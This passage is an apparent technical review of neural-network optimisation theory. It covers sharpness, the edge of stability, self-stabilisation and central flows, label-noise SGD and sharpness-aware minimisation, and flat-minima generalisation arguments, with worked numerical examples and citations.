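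The theorem applies near a smooth set of minimisers with positive curvature across it, and requires strong enough damping. Caporali and colleagues also tried the method on language models, which the theorem does not cover. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 400 steps from an initial sharpness of 1,475. Sharpness fell to 27 with their method and to 486 with the standard optimiser AdamW, but their method had a slightly higher validation loss, 3.28 compared with 3.18. In student-teacher experiments with mean-field scaling, the method consistently increased sharpness.

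Extreme flatness early in training can stop learning. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, trained image classifiers with very large, automatically chosen step sizes. For squared loss averaged over K classes, the sharpness of a network with biases in its last layer is at least 2/K. Some runs reached exactly this lower bound within the first 100 iterations and then did no better than random guessing. In at least one layer of these networks, over 95% of the units had outputs close to zero.

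The tangent kernel may explain why these runs stalled. If only the output biases still affect the predictions, each update shifts the outputs by the same amount for every example. The kernel then has K nonzero eigenvalues, however many examples there are, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The kernel therefore no longer gives a positive constant for the PL inequality, and gradient descent can stall at a high loss. The runs stalled at saddles, so low sharpness there did not indicate a flat minimum. When Galli and colleagues capped the step size at a value below K, the sharpness stayed slightly higher and the runs that had stalled trained successfully. They used only 5,000 images per dataset and say that larger experiments are needed.

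### Why cross-entropy is different

The Hessian matches the tangent kernel only at a minimum with zero residuals. Cross-entropy has no such minimum when the data are *separable*, meaning the model can classify every training example correctly, because the loss then approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

With cross-entropy loss, the curvature vanishes as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, unless the network's own derivatives grow fast enough to compensate. The first term of the Hessian is JᵀCJ, where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For one example with predicted class probabilities p, C is diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) notes, in proving that the sharpness tends to zero, that the largest eigenvalue of C is at most 1 − ‖p‖².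 With two classes, this bound is about 0.02 when the correct class has probability 0.99, and 0.0002 when it has probability 0.9999. The second term of the Hessian also shrinks, because it is proportional to the errors in the predicted probabilities.

The simplest case is a single weight w with loss ln(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 5, the loss and the curvature are both about 0.0067, and the PL ratio is about half that. At w = 10, all three are roughly 150 times smaller. No positive PL constant holds along the whole path, and gradient descent with a fixed step size reduces the loss only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

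As with the product model, adjusting the step size changes the result. If the step size is 1 divided by the current curvature, then once w is large, each step increases it by about 1 and reduces the loss by about 63%. The flattening slows training here only because the step size does not grow to match it.

Low sharpness late in cross-entropy training may therefore reflect confident predictions more than the kind of solution training found. In the one-weight model, every positive w classifies the example correctly, but the curvature is far lower at w = 10 than at w = 5. A penalty on large weights stops the weights from growing indefinitely and gives the loss a finite minimiser. The residuals at that minimiser are not zero, so the Hessian again contains both terms, and the tangent kernel alone does not determine the sharpness.

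## What happens when curvature reaches the limit set by the step size?

The quadratic ½ax² with a > 0 has curvature a and gradient ax, so each step of gradient descent with a fixed step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if a is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At curvature 19, the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks to about 0.5% of its initial size in 50 steps. At curvature 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as large as at the start. In higher dimensions, the limit applies to the sharpness.

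### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that neural networks usually reach this limit when trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed to 200, which is 2/η. The parameters then oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the *edge of stability*, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η and the loss kept falling over longer periods, although it often rose from one step to the next.

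Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise in sharpness *progressive sharpening*, and its cause is still unclear. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit, which shows that the larger step size had been limiting it.

Keeping sharpness below the limit set by the step size can require many more training steps. For a VGG image network on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow path. Gradient descent with a step size small enough to stay stable throughout would need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

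Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide networks and on easy tasks. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers over a wide range of learning rates. After they corrected for how strongly each optimiser scales the gradient, sharpness followed nearly the same curve for all ten until it reached the edge of stability. The rise in sharpness therefore seems to depend on the model and the data, not on the optimiser. At the lowest learning rates, sharpness ended below its initial value, but every run had 200,000 steps, so these runs covered only the beginning of the path, where sharpness falls before it rises.

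### Which half of the convergence proof fails

The proof of linear convergence under the PL inequality starts from smoothness, which gives

f(w_next) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(w)‖².

Here L only has to bound the curvature between one iterate and the next. At the edge of stability, even this local L is about 2/η or larger, so the bracket is zero or negative. The inequality then does not guarantee a decrease, however large the PL constant is.

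Setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness would restore the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tried this, and it did much worse than a fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed step size often raised the loss but allowed larger steps.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the recovery by the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. A function of two parameters shows how it works:

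f(x, s) = ½sx² − εs, with ε > 0.

The parameter s is the curvature in the x-direction, and the term −εs rewards increasing it, which produces progressive sharpening. One step of gradient descent gives

x_next = (1 − ηs)x,

s_next = s + η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is again 20, and training goes through a cycle:

1. While x is close to zero, s rises by about 0.002 per step.
2. Once s passes 20, x flips sign at every step and grows.
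3. When |x| exceeds √(2ε) = 0.2, the term −½x² outweighs ε, and s starts to fall.
4. Once s is below 20, x shrinks, and eventually s rises again.

If |x| is 0.002 when s first passes 20, s peaks at about 20.4 and |x| peaks at nearly 0.7. Then s drops to about 19.6 in fewer than 100 steps and takes more than 400 steps to climb back.

In a general loss, let u be the top eigenvector and S the sharpness. At a distance x along u from a point w, the gradient is approximately

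∇f(w + xu) ≈ ∇f(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term causes the oscillation. The last term adds a small gradient descent step on the sharpness, with step size ηx²/2. This term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates while the oscillation cancels. Damian and colleagues assume that the loss gradient keeps pushing the sharpness up and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit.

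The mechanism also requires x to start away from zero. If x is exactly zero in the example, it stays zero and s keeps rising past 20. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) adds a term −εx to prevent this and a cubic term in x that gradually damps the cycles.

### The central flow

The individual oscillations are hard to predict, especially when several eigenvalues are at the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe the time-averaged path. The average of x is zero, so the middle term of the gradient drops out, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². The averaged path follows

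dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

When ordinary gradient flow would push the sharpness above 2/η, only one value of σ² keeps it there:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇f⟩/‖∇S‖².

In the example, this gives σ² = 2ε = 0.04, which corresponds to the balance point |x| = 0.2. Substituting σ² into the equation removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η, and it moves along the boundary when it reaches it. For several eigenvalues, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

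The loss never rises along the central flow, because removing one component of the downhill direction cannot make it point uphill. The loss is higher at the actual iterates, which bounce between the walls of a valley while the flow runs along its floor. With one oscillating direction, the average difference in loss is σ²/η, or 0.4 in the example.

In experiments on several architectures, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from ordinary gradient flow. It followed the central flow less closely at large step sizes and after large loss spikes, which were more common with cross-entropy.

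The derivation is heuristic, but Berthier obtains the same flow as a limit. The loss in Berthier's calculation is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. As ε goes to zero, three timescales separate: the oscillation changes sign at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. This calculation is not rigorous either, and it assumes the limiting path stays in the stable region.

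### Why the curvature approaches 2/η

Self-stabilisation explains what happens near the limit. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an argument that applies from any starting point. Let d be one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along it. The gradient equals −d/η, so Taylor's formula gives exactly

f(w_next) − f(w) = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r).

Adding this up over K steps gives

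Σ‖d_k‖²(2/η − r_k) = 2(f(w₀) − f(w_K)).

If the loss is bounded below, the right-hand side cannot grow without limit. So if the sum of the squared step lengths does grow without limit, some steps must have curvature close to or above 2/η.

That condition fails on ½x² with η = 0.1, because the steps shrink so fast that their squared lengths have a finite sum. The curvature there is always 1, far below 2/η = 20. The identity therefore does not explain why networks sharpen while other functions don't. Litman also notes that the identity shows the curvature reaches 2/η, but not how long it stays there.

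The sharpness can also be well above 2/η, because a step need not follow the direction of highest curvature. *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports median sharpness between 0.90 and 1.62 times this limit for plain gradient descent in full-batch experiments on CIFAR-10, with higher values at larger step sizes. Lee and Lee propose using the curvature along the update instead, which stays closer to the limit. For plain gradient descent, this curvature is the same as Litman's r, which is below 2/η exactly when the step lowers the loss, so part of the agreement follows from the definition.

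### A proof of convergence from above the limit

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves that gradient descent can converge even if it starts where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The theorem covers losses of the form l(ab) under these assumptions:

- The function l has five continuous derivatives and a minimum at z* with l″(z*) > 0.
- The minimum is *product-stable*, which means that 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0 at z*.
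- The step size is small enough, ab starts close to z*, and l″(z*)(a² + b²) starts at 2/η or slightly above.

Product-stability holds, for example, if the curvature of l decreases on both sides of the minimum. The average curvature is then lower over larger oscillations, so the product ab settles into an oscillation of nearly constant size instead of diverging. The sharpness falls during this oscillation because each step slightly reduces the layer imbalance, as with squared loss. The oscillation shrinks as the sharpness approaches 2/η, and the iterates converge once the sharpness is below that limit.

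If the starting sharpness exceeds the limit by a certain margin, the final sharpness is approximately

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/(3(l‴)² − l⁗l″).

For l(z) = (z² − 1)² this is 2/η − 8η, or 199.92 when η = 0.01. The classical proof applies again there, but convergence is slow because each step multiplies a small error by about −0.9992. A tenfold reduction takes around 2,900 steps.

The theorem covers binary cross-entropy if the target probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, so that the minimum is finite. It excludes ½(ab − 1)² because the product-stability expression is zero for squared loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that, unlike in neural networks, training on such factorisation problems often ends with curvature well below 2/η. Gan's theorem is also local, so it does not explain how training reaches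 the edge. For neural networks, Gan only measured a many-dimensional version of the expression, which was positive while a small tanh network trained at the edge.

### Momentum, Adam and small batches

Momentum changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's method and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's, where β is the momentum parameter. At β = 0.9, these limits are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness rises to these limits and levels off there.

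Adam divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. Its stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling, called the *preconditioned sharpness*. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that this value settles near 38/η in full-batch training with β = 0.9. This is ten times Polyak's limit because Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, as Adam compensated with smaller steps in the steep directions. Adam can therefore enter sharp regions that gradient descent cannot.

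With small batches, the curvature varies from batch to batch. Suppose there is one parameter x, and half the batches have loss ax² and the other half have zero loss. Their curvatures are 2a and 0, with an average of a. One step of SGD multiplies x² on average by

½[1 + (1 − 2ηa)²],

which exceeds 1 when a > 1/η. The limit on the average curvature is therefore half the full-batch limit. But every batch that moves x has curvature 2a, and at the limit this equals 2/η.

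*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports a similar pattern in networks. *Batch sharpness*, the expected curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, settled around 2/η at every batch size. The sharpness of the full loss settled lower, by an amount that depended on the batch size.

### Language-model pretraining

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this regime in GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained the models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs.

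The stability limit depends on both the rescaling and the batch noise, and computing it directly is not feasible at this size. They estimated it by simulation instead:

1. At a checkpoint, replace each batch's loss with its second-order approximation and freeze Adam's rescaling.
2. Estimate the most negative curvature and add a quadratic penalty that cancels it. Without this, the approximation diverges at every learning rate.
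3. Run the optimiser on the approximation at a range of learning rates, using the same sequence of batches each time.
4. Find the lowest rate at which the parameters move beyond a set distance. If it is close to the actual learning rate, the model is at the edge of stability.

Many but not all checkpoints were at the edge. In the smallest model, the edge regime covered more of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than at 256. Below a threshold batch size, the regime disappeared after the early phase of training. Across five datasets, this threshold tended to be higher for datasets where larger batches still gave a nearly optimal final loss.

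Lowering the learning rate could take training out of the regime. Training later returned to it after some drops, but after a large enough drop it did not return during the run. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit on the learning rate was only about a tenth of the rate used. Training continued, but such high rates gave a worse final loss.

The losses had negative curvature throughout, so they were not convex even locally. After the initial learning rate warm-up, they were close to convex in the sense that the negative curvature was less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature.

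### Which conditions survive

The PL inequality, quadratic growth and the error bound are properties of the loss alone, so a large step size does not invalidate them. But the assumption that L stays below 2/η along the path fails, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss at every step. The central flow can be used as a replacement, because along its path sharpness never exceeds 2/η and the loss never rises.

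The PL inequality then has to hold for a shorter vector. Let g be the part of the gradient that remains after the central flow removes the component that would raise the sharpness. The loss falls at the rate η‖g‖², so exponential convergence follows if

‖g‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*)

along the flow. The ordinary PL inequality does not imply this. In the example ½sx² − εs, the gradient at x = 0 and s = 20 has length ε, but g is zero, so the central flow stops even though the loss could still fall. The proofs based on the tangent kernel bound the whole gradient, so they do not supply the stronger inequality either.

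A large step size can also make every minimum unstable. For example, the flattest minima of ½(ab − 1)² have sharpness 2, so all minima of this function are unstable when the step size is above 1.

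## How do gradient noise and sharpness-aware training move along a set of minima?

At the edge of stability, oscillations across a valley push the parameters towards lower sharpness. With a small step size, these oscillations die out, and plain gradient descent stays at the first minimiser it reaches. Gradient noise can keep the parameters moving along the set of minimisers, and so can *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a training method that evaluates each gradient a short distance away from the current parameters.

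### Fast across, slow along

Suppose the minimisers form a smooth surface, and something displaces the parameters from it in a direction with curvature λ. With a small step size η, the displacement fades within about 1/(ηλ) steps. The loss is constant along the surface, so gradient descent does not reverse small pushes along it, and these pushes can add up.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyse how SGD with a small step size η moves around and along a surface of minimisers. If the gradient noise persists at the minimisers, the parameters spread randomly within a small distance of the surface in about 1/η steps. On average, they move along the surface by only order η² per step, so they need order 1/η² steps to cover a fixed distance.

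The fast motion depends on a PL-type condition. Li and colleagues assume positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to the surface. This is the Morse–Bott property, which is equivalent to PL near the surface. If the local PL constant is μ, any displacement from the surface fades within about 1/(ημ) steps. Without such a condition, the pull toward the surface can be much weaker. For the loss y⁴, whose minimisers form the line y = 0, the pull shrinks faster than the displacement. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves a similar split for gradient flow with continuous random noise. PL gives fast convergence to the minimisers, followed by slower diffusion along them. The analysis of the slow phase does not need PL.

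### Why label noise lowers the Hessian trace

Ordinary SGD noise vanishes at an interpolating minimum. *Label-noise SGD* keeps the noise alive by adding a fresh random error, σ or −σ, to an example's target each time it uses that example. For squared loss and a model with one output, the resulting drift follows in four steps:

1. At an interpolating minimum, each example's gradient is ±σ times the gradient of the model's output. Averaged over the examples, the noise covariance is σ²JᵀJ/n, which is σ² times the Hessian. In a direction with curvature λ, the noise therefore has variance σ²λ.
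2. Each step shrinks the displacement x in that direction by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²σ²λ. The two balance when the average of x² is ησ²/(2 − ηλ), or about ησ²/2 for small η. Steep directions receive more noise but also pull back harder, so the spread is nearly the same in all of them.
3. The gradient at displacement x contains the term ½x²∇λ, the third-order term behind self-stabilisation, which does not average out. Summed over all directions, its average is (ησ²/4)∇tr(H), where tr(H) is the Hessian trace.
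4. Multiplying by the step size gives an average movement of −(η²σ²/4)∇tr(H) per step, of which only the part along the surface accumulates.

Li and colleagues prove that, as η goes to zero, the path over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² converges to a flow in this direction. An earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the parameters to move a distance that stays above zero in the limit.

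### The drift along ab = 1

In the product model with loss ½(ab − 1)², let r = ab − 1 and let ε = ±σ be the label error. One step changes the imbalance q = a² − b² to

q_next = (1 − η²(r − ε)²)q.

This is the earlier formula for gradient descent with r − ε in place of r. Even when the residual is close to zero, the imbalance now keeps falling by a fraction of about η²σ² per step. The trace, which is √(q² + 4) at a minimum, therefore falls towards 2, its value when a = b.

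At (4, ¼) with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a small residual shrinks by 16% per step, while the imbalance shrinks by less than 0.003%. Lowering the trace from 16.06 to 2.01 takes about 170,000 steps. The local PL constant falls with the trace, so by the end a small residual shrinks by only 2% per step.

### Does the drift reach the flattest minimum?

On the hyperbola ab = 1, the drift can only end where a² = b², which means a = b. On a general surface of minima, the drift could stop at a point where the trace is stationary along the surface but not at its minimum.

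Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove convergence to an approximate stationary point for a broad class of models. They assume:

- The model's outputs, and their first and second derivatives, are Lipschitz.
- The step size stays below 2 divided by an upper limit on the sharpness at global minimisers, with some margin.
- Near the minimisers, the loss is at most a constant times ‖∇f‖^(1+δ), for some δ between 0 and ½.
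- Training starts close to a point with almost zero loss.

The third condition allows the smallest nonzero curvature to shrink towards zero during training. It is weaker than PL, which is the special case δ = 1.

With batch size B and s = ησ²/B, they show that label-noise SGD behaves like gradient descent on f + sR, where

R = −(1/(2η)) Σ ln(1 − ηλ_i/2)

and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If s is small enough, the run comes close to an approximate stationary point of f/s + R within a polynomial number of steps. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. Larger steps add an extra penalty on the largest eigenvalues. With η = 0.1, where the stability limit is 20, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26 to R, close to a quarter of its value. An eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15, about three times a quarter of its value.

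A version for two-class problems flips labels at random. Flipping also gives cross-entropy a minimum at a finite output, which it lacks on separable data. With a flip probability of 0.2, that output is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Damian and colleagues tested label flipping on a ResNet-18 from two starting points that already classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, one of which came from first memorising random labels. The Hessian trace fell from both starting points.

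Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, prove that the trace reaches its lowest possible value for a class of two-layer networks, which the earlier theorem does not establish. The network's output on input x_i is Σφ(θ_j·x_i), a sum over m hidden units with weight vectors θ_j, and all output weights are fixed at 1. The inputs must have length 1 and be linearly independent. The activation function φ must have positive first and third derivatives and satisfy βφ″ ≤ (φ′)²φ‴ for some β > 0, as φ(z) = z³ + z does.

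From any starting point, label-noise SGD with a small enough step size then gets within any ε of both zero loss and the lowest trace among zero-loss solutions, with probability at least 1 − ε. This takes on the order of log(1/ε)/(η²σ²) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

A short calculation shows why there are no bad stationary points. Let z_ij = θ_j·x_i. On the zero-loss surface, the trace is proportional to the sum of φ′(z_ij)² over all units and examples, and the values φ(z_ij) for each example must add up to its target y_i. Because the inputs are linearly independent, the weights can produce any combination of values z_ij. At a stationary point there is then a number c_i for each example such that

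2φ′(z_ij)φ″(z_ij) = c_i·φ′(z_ij) for every unit j.

Dividing by φ′, which is positive, leaves φ″(z_ij) = c_i/2. Since φ‴ is positive, φ″ is strictly increasing, so z_ij is the same for every hidden unit and all the units respond identically to the training data. The harder part of the proof is showing how fast the trace falls. Far from stationary points it falls at least at a constant rate, and near them it is convex along the surface, which gives exponential convergence.

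The conditions exclude ReLU and tanh units, and linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, as in Chatterjee's criterion. In experiments with fewer dimensions than examples, the units gathered into a few groups instead of one.

The drift can also move a network out of the regime where its hidden layers barely change. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of learning in these networks, with label noise driving the transition to feature learning.

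### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point:

w_next = w − η∇f(w + ρ∇f(w)/‖∇f(w)‖).

The number ρ is the *perturbation radius*. Each step needs two gradient evaluations instead of one.

SAM with a fixed radius does not settle exactly at a minimiser, even on a quadratic. On ½λx² with ηλ < 1, it ends up jumping between two points at distance ηλρ/(2 − ηλ) on either side of zero. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that on a quadratic in many dimensions these jumps line up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian. For general losses, too, the gradient near the surface of minimisers becomes nearly parallel to the top eigenvector u. The gradient that SAM uses is then approximately

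∇f(w) + ρHu + ½ρ²∇S(w),

up to the sign of the second term, where S is the sharpness. To leading order, only the last term moves the parameters along the surface, by −(ηρ²/2)∇S per step. In self-stabilisation, the size of the oscillation determines this force. SAM sets it directly through ρ, so the effect does not require a step size near the stability limit.

In the product model, SAM reduces the imbalance by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.02% per step, about eight times the rate in the label-noise example.

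Wen and colleagues prove the general result for full-batch SAM, assuming the Morse–Bott property, a gap between the Hessian's two largest eigenvalues, small η, and ρ much smaller than η. With one example per step, SAM lowers the Hessian's trace instead. At an interpolating minimum of a model with one output, a single example's Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Each gradient is therefore aligned with the only direction in which that example's loss curves, and averaging the top eigenvalues over examples gives the trace. The case of intermediate batch sizes remains open, because different batches can have different top eigenvectors and the alignment can fail.

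### Three losses, three kinds of flatness

SAM was designed to minimise the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. This *worst-direction* loss takes a lot of computation, so SAM replaces the worst direction with the gradient direction, which gives the *ascent-direction* loss. A third version, the *average-direction* loss, averages the loss over random directions and appears in the generalisation bounds for SAM.

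Wen and colleagues show that, for small ρ, minimising these losses selects different minimisers. The table shows their result for the earlier example of two products, ab and cd, with targets 1 and 4, where the curvatures a² + b² and c² + d² are at least 2 and 8 at the minima.

| Loss | Evaluated at | Quantity minimised | Minima selected in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | The worst point within ρ | Largest eigenvalue | c² + d² = 8, a² + b² anywhere from 2 to 8 |
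| Ascent-direction | Distance ρ along the gradient | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | a² + b² = 2, c² + d² anything from 8 up |
| Average-direction | Distance ρ in a random direction | Trace | a² + b² = 2 and c² + d² = 8 |

Close to the surface of minimisers, the ascent-direction loss (middle row) depends on the gradient's direction and is lowest when the gradient points along the least curved direction perpendicular to the surface. Minimising this loss can therefore leave the largest curvature unchanged, and it also lowers the local PL constant.

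SAM does not behave this way, because its update omits the derivative of the perturbation and so is not the exact gradient of the ascent-direction loss. Without that term, the gradient aligns with the top eigenvector instead of the bottom one. The two approximations in full-batch SAM thus happen to cancel, and the method lowers the quantity its designers intended.

### A stability bound for SAM

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ask which minima SAM can stay near. For batch size b, they derive the bound

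λ_max ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3),

where λ_max is the sharpness and Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the full gradient during training. If Γ stays fixed, doubling the radius or halving the batch size lowers the bound by 21%, and doubling the step size lowers it by 37%.

The derivation covers squared loss near an interpolating minimum and replaces the model with its linear approximation. It assumes alignment, meaning that the gradient noise is strongest in directions of high curvature. Specifically, it assumes that the noise covariance is proportional to the loss and built from JᵀJ/n and the Hessian, which are close to each other. It also assumes that the full gradient is negligible compared with the gradients of single examples.

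Holding Γ fixed is a serious restriction. In the linearised model, doubling the radius ρ doubles the size of the jumps that SAM settles into, and therefore the length of the gradient. Γ/ρ then stays the same, so the bound no longer depends on the radius. The formula is therefore a weak basis for predicting how much a larger radius flattens the minimum.

There is better evidence that sharpness falls as the radius grows. Deng and Pang trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. Radius and sharpness were negatively correlated in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and the correlation was statistically significant in 49. These are rank correlations, so they do not test the cube root. The drift of −(ηρ²/2)∇S also predicts more flattening at larger radii.

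### When noise leads to sharper minima

For models with several outputs, label noise can instead move SGD toward sharper minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* solves this case for deep linear networks whose labels contain noise that the model cannot fit. With small steps, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. It therefore selects the minima with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which need not be the flattest.

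The smallest example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and each output should equal the corresponding input. Let hidden unit i receive input i with weight p_i and pass it to output i with weight 1/p_i, with all other weights zero. Every choice of p₁ and p₂ is a minimum, and the trace is

2(p₁² + 1/p₁² + p₂² + 1/p₂²),

which is lowest, at 8, when both are 1.

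Now let the labels of the two outputs have noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Each hidden unit has a weight to both outputs, even if one of these weights is currently zero, so its output weights receive noise from both. Its input weights receive noise only from the output it serves. With one example per step, the average squared gradient is the sum over both units of

(σ₁² + σ₂²)p_i² + 2σ_i²/p_i².

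This is smallest when p_i⁴ = 2σ_i²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the noise levels are equal, both weights are 1 and the minimum is the flattest. If the noise levels are 1 and 10, p₁² is about 0.14, and the unit for the less noisy output has a small input weight and a large output weight. The trace is then 18.7, more than twice its lowest value. With noise levels of 1 and 100, the trace is about 146. Computing the average change in each unit's layer imbalance under SGD gives the same balance point, so the result does not depend on the modified loss being accurate.

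In experiments with multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks, more uneven label noise also led to a higher trace. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when training switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. The paper suggests that noise may be uneven in language modeling too, because some words are much easier to predict than others. The theory covers only small step sizes, and larger ones might suppress the sharpening.

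These results differ in whether they assume that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian. If Σ is the covariance of the label noise across outputs, the gradient noise has covariance JᵀΣJ/n at a minimum that fits the noiseless targets, while the Hessian is JᵀJ/n when the label errors average to zero. The two are proportional if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. A model with one output and equal noise on every example always meets this condition, which is why flattening follows in the theorems of Li, Damian and Gatmiry and their colleagues. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for flattening. For example, if a model's two outputs are the separate products ab and cd, each weight affects only one output, and both products become balanced however uneven the noise is.

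Other kinds of noise lower other quantities. Li and colleagues show that noise of equal strength in all directions produces a random walk along the surface and a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues. Halving a small curvature reduces this sum as much as halving a large one, so the drift can lower the PL constant without reducing the sharpness.

For general noise, *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes SGD's drift as descent on a weighted sum of Hessian entries. The weights depend on the noise at the current point and are held fixed in each step. They change as the parameters move, so SGD may not steadily decrease any single quantity. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD circles along the minimisers forever.

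## What arguments connect curvature to generalisation?

Noise, large steps and sharpness-aware training can all lead to flatter minima, but this alone doesn't show that flatter minima generalise better. Two theoretical arguments link curvature to the generalisation gap, and they seem to conflict. One is based on how precisely the weights have to be specified, and favours low curvature. The other is based on how much the solution depends on any single training example, and favours a large PL constant.

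### Flat minima need fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error is nearly constant. They argue that the network takes fewer bits to describe because weights in such a region need only low precision. By the *minimum description length* principle, a network with a shorter description should overfit less.

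In a direction with curvature λ, the loss stays within ε of its minimum over an interval of length 2√(2ε/λ). Recording the weight to that precision takes ½log₂λ bits plus a constant, so quadrupling the curvature adds one bit.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. For a network chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its loss on new data exceeds its training loss by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Now fix a code in advance, and allow each network with a b-bit description a failure probability of 2^(−b)δ. If no codeword begins another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code satisfies

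generalisation gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits guarantees a gap of at most 0.08. For a million bits the bound is 2.6, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace limited precision with random noise. They compare two distributions over the parameters: a *prior* P, fixed before training, and a *posterior* Q, which may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. The proof has three steps:

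1. For any function g of the parameters, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P.
2. Let g be β times the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss, for a fixed β > 0. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^g under P is at most 1/δ times its mean over all possible training sets.
3. For losses between 0 and 1, that mean is at most e^(β²/(8n)).

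Together they give

new-data loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/β + β/(8n).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) start from a more general form in *Normalized Flat Minima*.

Curvature enters when Q adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each trained weight. The first-order effect on the training loss averages out, and the second-order effect is (σ²/2)·tr(H), where H is the Hessian. If P has the same spread around the starting weights, KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance from start to finish. More noise raises the first of these terms and lowers the second, and a flat minimum tolerates more noise. With the best σ and β, the bound exceeds the training loss by about

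0.94·(D²·tr(H)/n)^(1/3),

ignoring the small δ term and the minor cost of choosing σ and β after seeing the data. For n = 50,000, D = 10 and a trace of 10, this is 0.26. A trace of 100 raises it to 0.55.

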